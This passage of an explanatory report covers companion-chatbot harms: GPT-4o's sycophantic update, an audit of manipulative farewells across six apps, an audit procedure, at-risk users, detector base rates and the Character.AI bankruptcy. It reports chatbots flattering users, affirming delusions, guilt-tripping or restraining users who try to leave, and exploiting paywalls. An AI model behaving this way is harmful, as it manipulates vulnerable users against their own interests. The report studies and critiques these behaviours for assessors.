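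The experiment shows that this can happen but not how often, because all the users were simulated and the researchers chose scenarios where they expected trouble. The simulated users also rewarded encouragement to do harm, which is different from attachment. Still, anyone testing a product should deliberately include lonely, anxious and dependent user profiles, because a random selection can easily miss susceptible users. If 2% of users are susceptible, 50 conversations with randomly chosen profiles have a 36% chance of including no susceptible user (0.98⁵⁰).

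### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a milder version of this problem with real users. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, which then powered ChatGPT. The new version was much more sycophantic: it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Four days later, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI announced that it was withdrawing the update and admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

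OpenAI gave a fuller account in *Expanding on sycophancy*. The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI also suspected other changes, including one to memory, and thought that changes that looked good separately had combined badly. The thumbs data is a likely cause, but OpenAI didn't show how much of the effect it accounted for.

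OpenAI's pre-launch tests failed to catch the new version's sycophancy. The company gave the version to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, which replies they preferred and how much they used it. Users who enjoy flattery will produce good results on all three measures. Some expert testers had concerns about the model's manner, but, according to The Decoder, OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched because of the positive results. A company that trains a model on user approval needs tests that measure something other than approval.

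OpenAI listed emotional over-reliance among the risks of a sycophantic model, but it published no evidence that the update had made anyone dependent. The effect of flattery would also be hard to separate from the effect of warmth. The steering vector that Kirk and colleagues used to make a chatbot warmer also made it more sycophantic, and ordinary assistants have become warmer in recent years. If people grow more attached to a friendlier version of a product, an assessor should ask whether the company also tried a version that was just as friendly but willing to disagree.

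### What happens when a user says goodbye

A goodbye is a good moment to test a companion chatbot, because the user has just said they want to leave. Goodbyes are also fairly common. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) searched the logs of three chatbots and found a farewell in 12% to 23% of conversations. On some of the chatbots, more than half of the longest conversations included one.

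The researchers then audited six companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played a user who exchanged four messages with a character and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether each final reply was a manipulative farewell, meaning one that uses guilt, curiosity or pressure to keep the user talking. Their judgements agreed almost perfectly.

Manipulative farewells made up 59% of replies on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The average for these five was 37.4%. Flourish, the sixth app and a wellness companion run by a public benefit corporation, produced none. With 200 replies per app, the first five percentages could each be off by five to seven points, and Flourish's true rate could be as high as about 1.5%.

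In a separate experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and sent a goodbye message. They then received either a neutral reply or a manipulative one taken from the audit. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Tactic | Reply in the experiment | Share of manipulative farewells in the audit | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
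|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | "Goodbye and take care." | – | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| Fear of missing out | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 15.5% | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going." | 13.4% | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Pressure to respond | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 19.8% | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
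| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21.1% | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Not tested | 3.2% | – | – |

(The shares add up to more than 100% because one reply could use several tactics.)

Every tactic kept people chatting longer than the neutral goodbye did. The paper's headline figure, a boost of "up to 14×", looks large because people in the neutral group sent only about a quarter of a message on average. The largest increase in time was 82 seconds.

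Much of that extra engagement came from people who were still trying to leave. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations in which the participant answered the manipulative reply, and in 75% of them the participant said again that they wanted to go. Many were being polite. One participant, whose arm the character had grabbed, offered to talk again after eight that evening. A company's dashboard would count all of these messages as engagement.

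Participants also rated how they had felt just after the reply. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why they stayed. Anger explained some of the extra messages and words but not the extra time, which fits people sending a quick objection. Curiosity explained the effect of "one more thing". These explanations are less secure than the main result because they come from statistical models of people's recollections. A second experiment with 1,160 people gives better support for the finding about enjoyment. Those who received the curiosity hook were more curious than those who received a neutral goodbye (about 68 against 51 out of 100), but did not expect to enjoy continuing the chat any more than they did.

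The curiosity hook was the most effective tactic and also the one people minded least. When another 1,137 people read the replies, the restraint and neglect messages made them much more inclined to quit the app and warn others, while the curiosity hook had no detectable effect on either. An assessor who relies on complaints will therefore find the crude tactics but miss the most effective one. A later summary, Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), adds that curiosity was less likely to make people stay when they perceived manipulative intent, so noticing the tactic does seem to help users.

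None of this shows that manipulative farewells cause attachment, because the participants were new to the chatbot and the researchers measured how many minutes they stayed. De Freitas has since proposed that such farewells could cause attachment, because replies that simulate distress may engage people's urge to look after others. Leaving would then feel like abandoning someone in need as well as giving up a source of comfort. If so, pleading should work better on attached users. It was the weakest of the five tactics among new users, and nobody has yet tested it on people with an established bond.

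### What young adults in chatbot romances describe

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, September 2026) reports interviews with 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot. Thirteen of them also shared excerpts from their chats. The participants had used more than a dozen products, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as well as companion apps.

Some of the replies they described resemble the manipulative farewells but occur throughout a relationship. When one man told his companion that he was tired of studying, it asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. A woman visiting her boyfriend got phone notifications from her companion asking why she was "with a person and not me right now". Another woman's companion would angrily block her after arguments, and winning him back used up her free messages, so she had to pay to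 continue.

Chen and Hiniker call such features relationship-based deceptive patterns, which they define as interface patterns that "exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships" so that users serve the product's interests and not their own. The term is useful because it covers more than false statements. For example, a chatbot that ends its reply with yet another question doesn't mislead users about the facts, but it relies on users answering out of politeness.

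The study can show that these things happen and what they feel like, but not how common they are. The researchers recruited on Reddit, RedNote and Discord and contacted some people who had already posted about their relationships, so the sample probably over-represents intense users. Participants chose which excerpts to share. All of them had a romantic relationship with a chatbot, and the study didn't compare them with people who had used the same products without forming a bond.

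Participants may also be wrong about what caused their attachment. Several said they felt cared for when the chatbot remembered small details. But in Kirk and colleagues' trial, which randomized whether the chatbot had a memory, memory made almost no difference to attachment. Memory may matter more over a year of confiding in a chatbot than over a month of short sessions, or these participants may have attributed to memory a feeling that came from the chatbot's warmth.

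### An audit procedure

An assessor with access to company records can complete all the steps below, and an assessor without access can do much of the work using test accounts. Each test should use several new accounts, the same script for each version of the product, and user profiles that include lonely and dependent people as well as contented ones.

1. **Objective.** Ask what the company trains its model to achieve, what any reward model predicts, how many candidate replies it chooses from, and which numbers decide whether a new version launches. "User satisfaction" is not a sufficient answer, because it could mean a thumbs-up, a returning customer or a problem solved.
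2. **Prompts.** Obtain the hidden instructions for the persona and look for goals the user can't see, such as keeping the conversation going or expressing loneliness. Transcripts alone may not reveal these. Even instructions that sound harmless can matter. Yun and colleagues found that persistent follow-ups such as "I want to know more about how that made you feel" made the chatbot seem more intentional and sometimes left people feeling pushed.
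3. **Memory.** Run the same conversations with memory on and off. Record what the chatbot brings up and when. Remembering an operation so that it can ask how it went is different from mentioning a user's fear of abandonment when they try to cancel.
4. **Notifications.** Leave accounts idle for a day, a week and a month, and save every message that arrives. Check whether the messages claim that the character is hurt or waiting, and whether they become more frequent or emotional as the absence grows.
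5. **Farewells.** Say goodbye at least 200 times per product, after long conversations as well as short ones, and have people who don't know which product they are reading classify the replies. Count how often the user has to repeat the goodbye. Test account deletion and cancellation in the same way.
6. **Paywalls.** Note where free messages run out and what the character was doing just before. If quarrels, confessions and cliffhangers have nothing to do with the limit, they should be no more common in the last ten free messages than in the ten before. If they cluster at the limit, ask the company why.

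This procedure finds features that could cause attachment. To show that a feature does cause it, the company or a researcher has to remove that feature for a randomly chosen group and measure separation distress, reliance and minutes of use over several weeks. Chai's test ran for 30 days on groups of new users, so a company that already runs such tests for retention could add a few questions about distress at little cost.

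### Whether engagement proves intent

A feature may well keep people talking, and the company may well profit when they do. Critics often infer from this that the company meant to make people dependent, but this conclusion doesn't follow.

People may keep using a chatbot because they enjoy it. Chai openly set out to increase engagement and described its aim as an entertaining chatbot. Its results suggest that people returned partly because they got fewer replies they disliked. This is good evidence that Chai intended to engage users, but little evidence that it intended to make them dependent.

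A harmful feature can also appear without anyone choosing it. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, training on approval was enough to produce manipulation, and OpenAI launched a sycophantic model and soon regretted it. Language models learn from human writing, which contains many reluctant goodbyes and jealous lovers. In the most disturbing case Chen and Hiniker report, a character threatened suicide when a woman tried to leave him. Another user had created the character, based on someone in a book who had a mental illness. The threat isn't evidence of a plan to retain her, though the platform may still be responsible for allowing it.

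The farewell audit gives mixed evidence on this point. Flourish avoided manipulative farewells, so the other companies at least tolerated them. But if those companies had tuned their farewells to keep people longest, the curiosity hook should have been the most common tactic, and it made up only 15.5% of manipulative farewells. Chai, which had published a method for maximising engagement, had the lowest rate of manipulative farewells among the five apps that used them, though it may have changed its method since 2023.

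A feature that raises engagement is weak evidence that a company set out to make its users dependent, because nearly all successful entertainment products have such features. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an assessor starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that a company had this intention. If 95% of companies with the intention have such a feature, and so do 80% of companies without it, finding one raises the probability to only 23%. Now suppose the assessor instead finds a memo in which staff choose a feature because lonely users struggle to leave. If 30% of companies with the intention would have written such a memo, and 1% of the others, finding it raises the probability from 20% to 88%.

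The best evidence of intent is therefore what a company knew and what it did next. XiaoIce's developers knew of the risk, writing that users "might become addicted after chatting with XiaoIce for a very long time". Having found one text conversation that lasted over 29 hours, they imposed a break after 30 minutes. The company seems to have wanted emotional bonds and tried to limit the damage, whether or not the break was enough. OpenAI also acted to limit damage when it withdrew its update within days.

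Proof of intent isn't always necessary, since the legal tests for unfair and deceptive practices depend largely on the effect on consumers. Where intent matters, it can form after a product launches. The companies in the farewell audit have been able to read the results since 2025. If one of them tried a plain goodbye, saw people leave sooner and went back to pleading with users to stay, the record of that decision would be far stronger evidence of intent than the pleading itself.

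## How to identify the users most at risk

People who worry about "vulnerable users" may mean that a group, such as teenagers, uses chatbots more than other people do, that the same amount of use harms that group more, or that people turn to chatbots because they are already in difficulty.

A chatbot can harm more people in one group because more of them use it, which is easy to mistake for greater susceptibility. Suppose 200 of 1,000 lonely people use a companion chatbot, 100 of 1,000 other people do, and the chatbot harms one user in ten in both groups. It harms 20 lonely people and 10 others, even though the lonely users are no more susceptible. A survey can show that a group uses chatbots more. Researchers have to follow people over time to show that a difficulty such as loneliness came before the chatbot use. To show that a group is more susceptible, they have to compare groups with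 the same exposure, and few have done so.

### What the evidence shows about each group

Loneliness is the sign of risk with the best evidence. De Freitas reviews a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 90% of whom were lonely, compared with 53% of similar students. The survey shows that lonely people use Replika more, but not whether the loneliness or the use came first. The year-long panel by Folk and Dunn suggests that isolation often precedes use. One user in the study by Nguyen and colleagues was sad to be confiding in an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". Lonely people also seem to use the same product more emotionally. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial who were lonelier at the start showed more emotional cues in their conversations. None of these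 findings shows that the same amount of use harms lonely people more than others.

Among older people, the available evidence is fairly encouraging. Chen, Yang and Chang (2026), in *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, 168 of whom used AI for companionship. After adjustment for health, household and digital circumstances, users were less lonely than non-users. The gap was about 1.6 points on a short loneliness scale for people with few friends and relatives (the lower quartile) and 0.7 points for people with many (the upper quartile). Among users, however, more dependent people were lonelier, even at the same frequency of use. The survey was conducted only once, so people who got nothing from a chatbot may already have stopped using it. It also included no younger people, so it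 can't show whether old age makes people more or less susceptible.

People with an anxious attachment style fear abandonment and want frequent reassurance, which a chatbot can supply at any hour. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) lists attachment style among the factors that alter how companions affect people, but much of the evidence concerns related traits. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) lists studies that link dependence with social anxiety, low self-esteem and fear of judgement. These links are mostly correlations at a single point in time and would fit any of the three claims. The questionnaires for attachment style and dependence may also overlap, since someone who fears abandonment will probably agree that they couldn't bear to lose a chatbot.

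Zhang and colleagues cite a nationally representative 2025 survey in which roughly three-quarters of American teenagers had tried a companion chatbot and more than half used one at least a few times a month. Teenagers who have tried one are not necessarily attached to it. The best evidence on whether distress or dependence comes first is a study in the review that surveyed 3,843 adolescents twice. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. This supports the claim that young people in difficulty turn to chatbots, apparently to escape their problems.

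Teenagers on forums about Character.AI describe lost sleep, falling grades and relapses after quitting, though people who post about a problem aren't a fair sample of users. Chatbots may plausibly harm teenagers more than adults because teenagers are still learning social skills, but in the review this is one article's argument, not a measured difference between the age groups.

The adolescent study also suggests that existing mental illness leads people to chatbots. Another study in the review surveyed 283 people with mental health problems, who reported harmful replies, overreliance and social withdrawal. The survey had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that mental illness made these experiences more likely.

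### When the same chatbot helps one person and harms another

Group averages can hide opposite effects on different people. In *The AI Amplifier Effect*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 people in romantic relationships with chatbots, recruited from a Chinese-language online community. Some had benefited, some had got worse, and some had experienced a neutral effect. The researchers propose that a chatbot intensifies the user's existing emotional state because it offers little friction.

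If that is right, contented people should become more contented and lonely people lonelier. Interviews can't really test this, because someone whose relationship with a chatbot went badly may decide in hindsight that they were in a bad state to begin with. The Guangzhou survey doesn't fit the prediction well, since the users with the fewest human contacts had the largest advantage over non-users. A proper test would measure people's moods first and then randomly assign them to use a chatbot or not.

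Sahandi and Banks studied 467 British and American adults who talked to AI socially and sorted them statistically into five groups, from people who treated the chatbot as an object to people who had a close bond with it. The most bonded group was the least lonely (2.6 on a seven-point scale), and the most detached group was the loneliest (4.1). Chatbots may have relieved the bonded users' loneliness, or people with good social lives may bond with chatbots more easily. The bonded group contained only about 30 people, and group membership explained just 4% of the variation in loneliness.

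The study is more useful for showing which warning signs are unreliable. The most bonded users averaged only 3.9 out of 7 on whether their chatbot could feel, so an assessor who looks for belief in chatbot consciousness will miss many close bonds. The most bonded users also valued the chatbot's practical usefulness more than anyone else did, so someone who uses one for work all day may also be deeply attached to it. Weekly hours of use were not significantly linked to loneliness.

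### Delusions, self-harm and withdrawal

Much of what the public knows about severe harm comes from news reports and lawsuits that describe people whose delusions grew, or who died by suicide, after long exchanges with chatbots. Diel and colleagues treat these cases as a reason to investigate, but point out that the cases don't show how common such harm is or what caused it. They reviewed 119 articles, but looked only for harms and did not grade the quality of the studies, so their review can't be used to weigh harms against benefits.

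Six of the seven articles the review found on delusions are theoretical. They suggest that a chatbot could worsen a delusion by keeping someone awake, by replacing people who would have disagreed, or by endorsing a false belief that the user then repeats with more confidence. The seventh article involved no patients and tested chatbots on simulated users whose messages became steadily more delusional. The chatbots reinforced the delusions to varying degrees, and more so when the user only hinted at them.

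In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. In some, Claude told users emphatically ("CONFIRMED") that they were right about being stalked or watched, and the users' claims grew more elaborate as it agreed. Users showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief in about one in 2,100 conversations (0.048%), though the transcripts can't show whether they would have adopted it anyway. In a separate set of rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with more potential to distort beliefs or decisions, so a company can't rely on complaints to find the users involved.

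To test how chatbots respond to suicide risk and other crises, researchers have mostly sent them invented messages and judged the replies. Of the review's 29 studies of mental health support, 18 used this method and only two used patients' own conversations. Chatbots typically gave adequate safety information when a message mentioned suicide, but they misjudged the severity of some cases, and some replies were incomplete or potentially harmful. Researchers haven't established how such replies affect the people who receive them.

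Reports of benefit have the same weakness. In the survey of student Replika users, 30 people (3%) said without prompting that the chatbot had halted their suicidal thoughts, and they were more likely to be depressed than the other users. They may well be right, but an assessor who accepts their accounts as proof that chatbots save lives would have to apply the same standard to accounts of chatbots causing deaths.

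Social withdrawal is better studied, though mostly through surveys that question each person only once. These surveys consistently link problematic use with loneliness and depression. In interviews and forum posts, some users describe neglecting their responsibilities and other people. The only experiment the review lists on this subject, the MIT and OpenAI trial, found no significant effect of the type of chatbot people were assigned.

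### How many users show signs of risk

Companies can look for rare problems that a survey of a few hundred people would miss. Phang and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI or MIT, ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations. They focused on "power users" of its voice mode, people who ranked among the 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. Of about 6,000 power users who spoke mainly English, most rarely or never showed any given sign of emotional use. The top tenth showed the signs regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations.

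Emotional use is concentrated in a small group, at least among heavy voice users. The study was not designed to find other kinds of emotional users, and would have excluded someone who types to ChatGPT about her loneliness for ten minutes each night. Heavy use was also a weak predictor of how people felt. In a survey of 4,076 people, power users were only slightly more likely than a random sample of voice users to consider ChatGPT a friend, and few people in either group did.

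Emotional use is concentrated among some users, so the share of conversations that are emotional can't be read as the share of people who have them. Suppose 1,000 people have ten conversations each, and 290 of the 10,000 conversations are emotional. These could come from 290 people who had one each or from 29 people who had only emotional conversations. Either way, the share is 2.9%, the figure that Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) reports for conversations in which adults sought advice, coaching, counselling, company or roleplay for emotional or psychological reasons. Claude's training discourages romantic roleplay, so the share of such conversations on a companion app is probably far higher.

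Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives a figure of about 6% for people asking what they should do in their own lives. More than half of those questions concerned health or careers, so the higher figure doesn't mean that emotional use doubled in a year.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of weekly users who show signs of heightened attachment, suicidal planning or intent, or psychosis or mania. Sharma and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 800 million, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people. Many people in a group that large would be in crisis whatever ChatGPT did, so the estimates don't measure harm from the product. They also cover only one week, and the share over a whole year would be higher because different people have crises at different times. Diel and colleagues still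 relied on OpenAI's estimates in August 2026, and noted that nobody had independently verified them.

| Source | What it counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Emotional conversations | 4,459,238 Claude conversations | 2.9% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Companionship and roleplay | The same conversations | Under 0.5% |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Requests for personal guidance | About 639,000 Claude conversations, from different users | About 6% |
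| Sharma and colleagues | Signs of severe vulnerability, such as acute crisis | 1.5 million Claude conversations | About 0.3% |
| OpenAI | Possible heightened attachment | ChatGPT users active in a week | 0.15% |
| OpenAI | Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | ChatGPT users active in a week | 0.15% |
| OpenAI | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | ChatGPT users active in a week | 0.07% |

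(The three OpenAI groups overlap, so their shares can't be added.)

By contrast, one survey in the review by Diel and colleagues classed 76% of 1,000 chatbot users as lightly to moderately dependent, about 500 times OpenAI's figure for heightened attachment. Much of the gap must come from differences in what each counted, since a questionnaire can class someone as lightly dependent for mildly agreeing with a few items. A prevalence figure is of little use in a complaint without its definition and denominator.

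### Why most alarms would be false

Even if a company can estimate how many users are at risk, finding them and stepping in automatically is difficult because they are so rare, as with the search for signs of dependence in chat logs. Suppose 0.15% of users are dangerously attached, and a detector has 90% sensitivity (it flags 90% of them) and 99% specificity (it correctly passes over 99% of everyone else).

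1. Among 1 million users, 1,500 are dangerously attached and 998,500 are not.
2. The detector flags 1,350 of the 1,500 and misses 150.
3. It also flags 1% of the 998,500, which is 9,985 people.
4. It flags 11,335 people in total. It is right about 1,350 of them, or 12%.

About seven out of eight of the detector's flags are wrong, even though the detector sounds excellent. For half of its flags to be right, it would need a specificity of about 99.86%. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and says it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases.

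The same errors can distort prevalence estimates. The detector in this example flags 1.1% of users, so a company that reported the flagged share as the true share would overstate the problem more than sevenfold. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the error rates behind its 0.15% figure, but it warns that small differences in measurement can change the figures a lot.

Whether a 12% hit rate is good enough depends on how the company responds to a flag. Each correct alarm comes with about 7.4 false ones, so an intervention is worthwhile only if it helps a person at risk at least 7.4 times as much as it harms someone who isn't. Showing a helpline number easily meets that standard when the risk is suicide, but locking an account probably doesn't when the risk is attachment. Alerting another person is somewhere in between. OpenAI sends parents safety notifications about their teenagers' use of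 ChatGPT and has announced a similar feature that notifies a contact the user chooses. A false alarm to a parent may expose a teenager's private conversation and teach the teenager not to confide in anyone, whereas an adult who has chosen a contact has at least agreed to the risk.

A second check helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. With the same accuracy, it would leave 1,215 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so 92% would be correct. The two checks together would miss 285 of the 1,500 people at risk. But two programs that read the same transcript will tend to make the same mistakes. Someone writing a sad novel could easily set off a false alarm in both. Asking the user is a more independent check, and a question does less damage than a lockout if the alarm is false.

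### Whether to call users vulnerable

Some people object that the word "vulnerable" insults competent adults. People take emotional risks whenever they fall in love, and nobody screens them first. One woman interviewed by Pang and colleagues had feared losing her AI partner to "the edicts of the platform". A restriction meant to protect her could itself have harmed her. Diel and colleagues share the worry that harmless bonds will be treated as an illness, which is familiar from the debate over addiction language. The base-rate problem strengthens the objection, because if a company labelled as vulnerable everyone its detector flagged, most of those labels would be wrong.

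Defenders of the term can reply that vulnerability is often a temporary state, not a type of person. Sharma and colleagues define it this way, on a scale that runs from a stable life with good support, through acute distress or a major disruption, to a crisis that severely impairs judgement. Almost anyone could move up that scale after a bereavement and come down again some months later. The researchers also found that conversations with more vulnerable users more often had the potential to distort beliefs or decisions. This finding supports the term less than it seems to, because the same model rated both the user's vulnerability and the potential for distortion from the same transcript.

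A product can also make someone vulnerable. Nguyen and colleagues describe users who grew accustomed to a particular kind of attention and affection from their companion and were hurt when its behaviour changed. Those users may have been secure when they downloaded the app, so a company that screened for risk only at sign-up could have missed them.

The reply is a good reason to record circumstances instead of labels. "He lost his job in March, was sleeping four hours a night, and had stopped seeing friends" is more informative and less insulting than "vulnerable user". It also lets an assessor check what the chatbot did during those weeks and whether the company could have known about his situation. But the reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because to notice a temporary crisis, a company has to keep monitoring everyone's private conversations, and the great majority of users are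 fine.

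## How to assess the harm when a chatbot is changed, closed or sold

The company behind a companion chatbot can replace its language model, switch off a feature, or close or sell the service, usually without asking users. Users may then lose the companion they knew, money they have already paid, or control over what they confided. These losses can occur separately. A subscriber whose companion disappears may get a refund and still grieve, and a user whose chats pass to a new owner may notice no change in the companion.

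### Why a software change can feel like losing a person

People recognise a companion by how it talks, what it remembers and what they do together. A company can change all of these while keeping the same name and picture. In the invented case above, suppose the company installs a new model for Maya's chatbot boyfriend. He still knows about her sister, but he writes in brisk paragraphs and no longer teases Maya. She may feel that a stranger is using his name. Researchers call this identity discontinuity.

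Two terms from grief research fit her situation. A loss is ambiguous when someone is gone in one sense and still there in another, as with a parent who has dementia. Grief is disenfranchised when other people don't accept it as grief. Maya can still open the app and get an answer, so it is unclear whether she has lost him. Her manager is also unlikely to give her a day off to mourn.

*Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief Following the Alteration or Loss* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 studies, selected from 1,450 records, of how users respond when a chatbot is changed or lost. Seven studies were qualitative, two mined online text, two were one-off surveys and three used mixed methods. Users described crying, confusion and sleeplessness, and some accused the developers of murder. Some tried to restore the old personality with new prompts, or rebuilt the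 character on another service from saved chats. Others deleted the app or began spending more time with people, so the loss can also have good effects.

The review shows that this grief occurs, but not how common it is or how much of it the changes caused. The accounts of depression and withdrawal come largely from researchers categorizing what users said or posted, not from clinical diagnoses. Some of the studies covered people who feared losing a companion that had not changed.

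### How to measure the distress

Researchers could adapt bereavement questionnaires such as the Inventory of Complicated Grief, which covers yearning, disbelief and bitterness after a death, but some items would fit chatbots badly. One item is about hearing the dead person's voice, which a user with saved voice messages can do at any time. American psychiatric criteria for prolonged grief disorder also require that a person died at least a year earlier, so the loss of a chatbot doesn't qualify. An assessor can still ask how long the distress lasted and whether it stopped the user sleeping, working or seeing friends.

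The harder problem is knowing how users would have felt without the change. A company could find out by first making the change for a randomly chosen half of them. Suppose the share who sleep badly rises from 20% to 29% in that half, and from 20% to 23% in the other half. The change then accounts for 6 of the 9 percentage points.

Outsiders have to rely on what users post. In the largest such study, *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) collected 30 disruptions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. For the 19 disruptions with a clear date and enough discussion, they analysed 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after. They used automated classifiers to label each one for signs of anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness and suicidal thoughts. They then used a statistical model to compare posts after the change with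 the earlier trend, adjusting for posts in forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa.

| Sign of distress in posts | Change in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety, after an average disruption | +10.1% | +0.3% to +20.6% |
| Stress, after an average disruption | +5.8% | +0.2% to +11.9% |
| Suicidal expression, after an average disruption | +11.5% | −1.2% to +25.3% |
| Extra suicidal expression if the change removed something that sustained the relationship | +45.6% | +10% to +91% |
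| Extra loneliness if it did so | +35.2% | +3% to +77% |
| Extra loneliness if the company gave no practical help with the transition | +49.2% | +7% to +108% |

If 2% of posts in a forum normally show suicidal expression, an 11.5% rise in the odds raises the share to only about 2.2%. The effects also seem to fade. The extra loneliness in communities without transition help shrank by 3.8% a day, and at that rate it would disappear in about ten days.

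Several weaknesses in the study probably exaggerate the effect. Do and colleagues included a change only if it cut off users' access altogether or had provoked a documented backlash. Distressed users may post more after a change while contented ones stay quiet, which would raise the share of distressed posts even if nobody felt worse. A classifier may mistake "they killed her" or "I can't live without him" for suicidal expression. The finding about transition help is based on few events, because only eight of the 30 disruptions came with such help and not all of those were in the Reddit analysis.

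### Replika, Soulmate and GPT-4o

The three best-known cases differ in what users lost and how much warning they had.

| Change | What users lost | Warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, February 2023 | Erotic role-play; the companion remained | None | The company restored it in March for people who had joined before February |
| Soulmate, 2023 | The whole service | About a week | Many users tried to recreate their companion elsewhere |
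| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 | One model; ChatGPT remained | None | OpenAI restored it to paying users within days, then retired it in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice |

The amount of code a company changes is a poor guide to the harm. Replika's change was the smallest technically, since it removed only one feature, but the chatbot now refused intimate messages it had accepted the day before. De Freitas and colleagues, whose study Do and colleagues summarise, found that such changes could lead to mourning and worse mental health even though users could still talk to their companion.

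When the companion app Soulmate shut down, users lost their chatbots completely but had time to prepare. The researcher Jaime Banks collected written answers from 58 of them around the time of the shutdown, and many described the loss as a literal or metaphorical death. People who answer questions about a shutdown are probably more upset than those who move on, so the answers can't show how a typical customer felt.

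OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a general-purpose assistant, in an ordinary upgrade to GPT-5. Many users objected that they had lost a friend. A study of the #Keep4o protests found that some people valued the model for their work and others as an irreplaceable companion, and that they cared about being able to choose. OpenAI later brought GPT-4o back, which shows that it could have kept the model available during the upgrade. The protests don't show that users were dependent on the model, since people also protest when a company discontinues a tool they like.

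Researchers haven't measured the same outcomes in all three cases, so nobody can say which did the most harm. The cases do suggest that warning and continued access are separate protections. Soulmate's users were warned before they lost access, while Replika's users kept access but got no warning of the change.

### The Character.AI bankruptcy

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, after settling several families' lawsuits earlier that year. Chapter 11 lets a company deal with its debts and sell assets under a court's supervision. The company wanted to sell or license all or nearly all of its assets, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

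Disney's opening bid of $20 million would buy certain legal claims and a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some intellectual property (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). It would not buy the app, so users' characters and chats were among the assets that still needed a buyer.

On 14 October the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia warned that any buyer of the app or its data would have to meet nine conditions. *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026) reports that these include effective age checks and the removal of characters posing as therapists, doctors and lawyers. A buyer could train models on chats only to the extent users had consented, and would have to apply a user's refusal of targeted advertising to the whole account, not just one device. The standard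 contract the company filed for bidders on 5 November contained none of these conditions.

*Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC was formed on 13 November and that Character Technologies accepted its $10 million opening bid for the app the next day. Character Technologies tried to keep the bidder's backer secret. The judge approved the opening bid only on condition that the company name the backer, which was the investment firm Octave Advisors, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026).

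At the states' urging, the court also ordered the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman to advise it on any sale of user data. The official who oversees bankruptcy cases chose Lucy Thompson, a privacy specialist, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's announcement, *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026). By 24 November the coalition had grown to 42 attorneys general. They asked the court to reject the proposed terms, or at least to exclude children's conversations and other sensitive information. By their count, the data covered more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. It included location-related data and the risk scores the company had assigned to users it flagged.

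The company announced the auction result on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs won the app, brand and AI models with a bid worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won its licence for $20 million. If the sale to Smirks and Pangs falls through, a backup bidder, Immersive Holdings, can buy the app.

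As of 5 December, the court has not ruled on either sale. The hearing was due on 3 and 4 December but is now set for 7 and 8 December. If the judge approves the sales, the company expects to complete both around 31 December.

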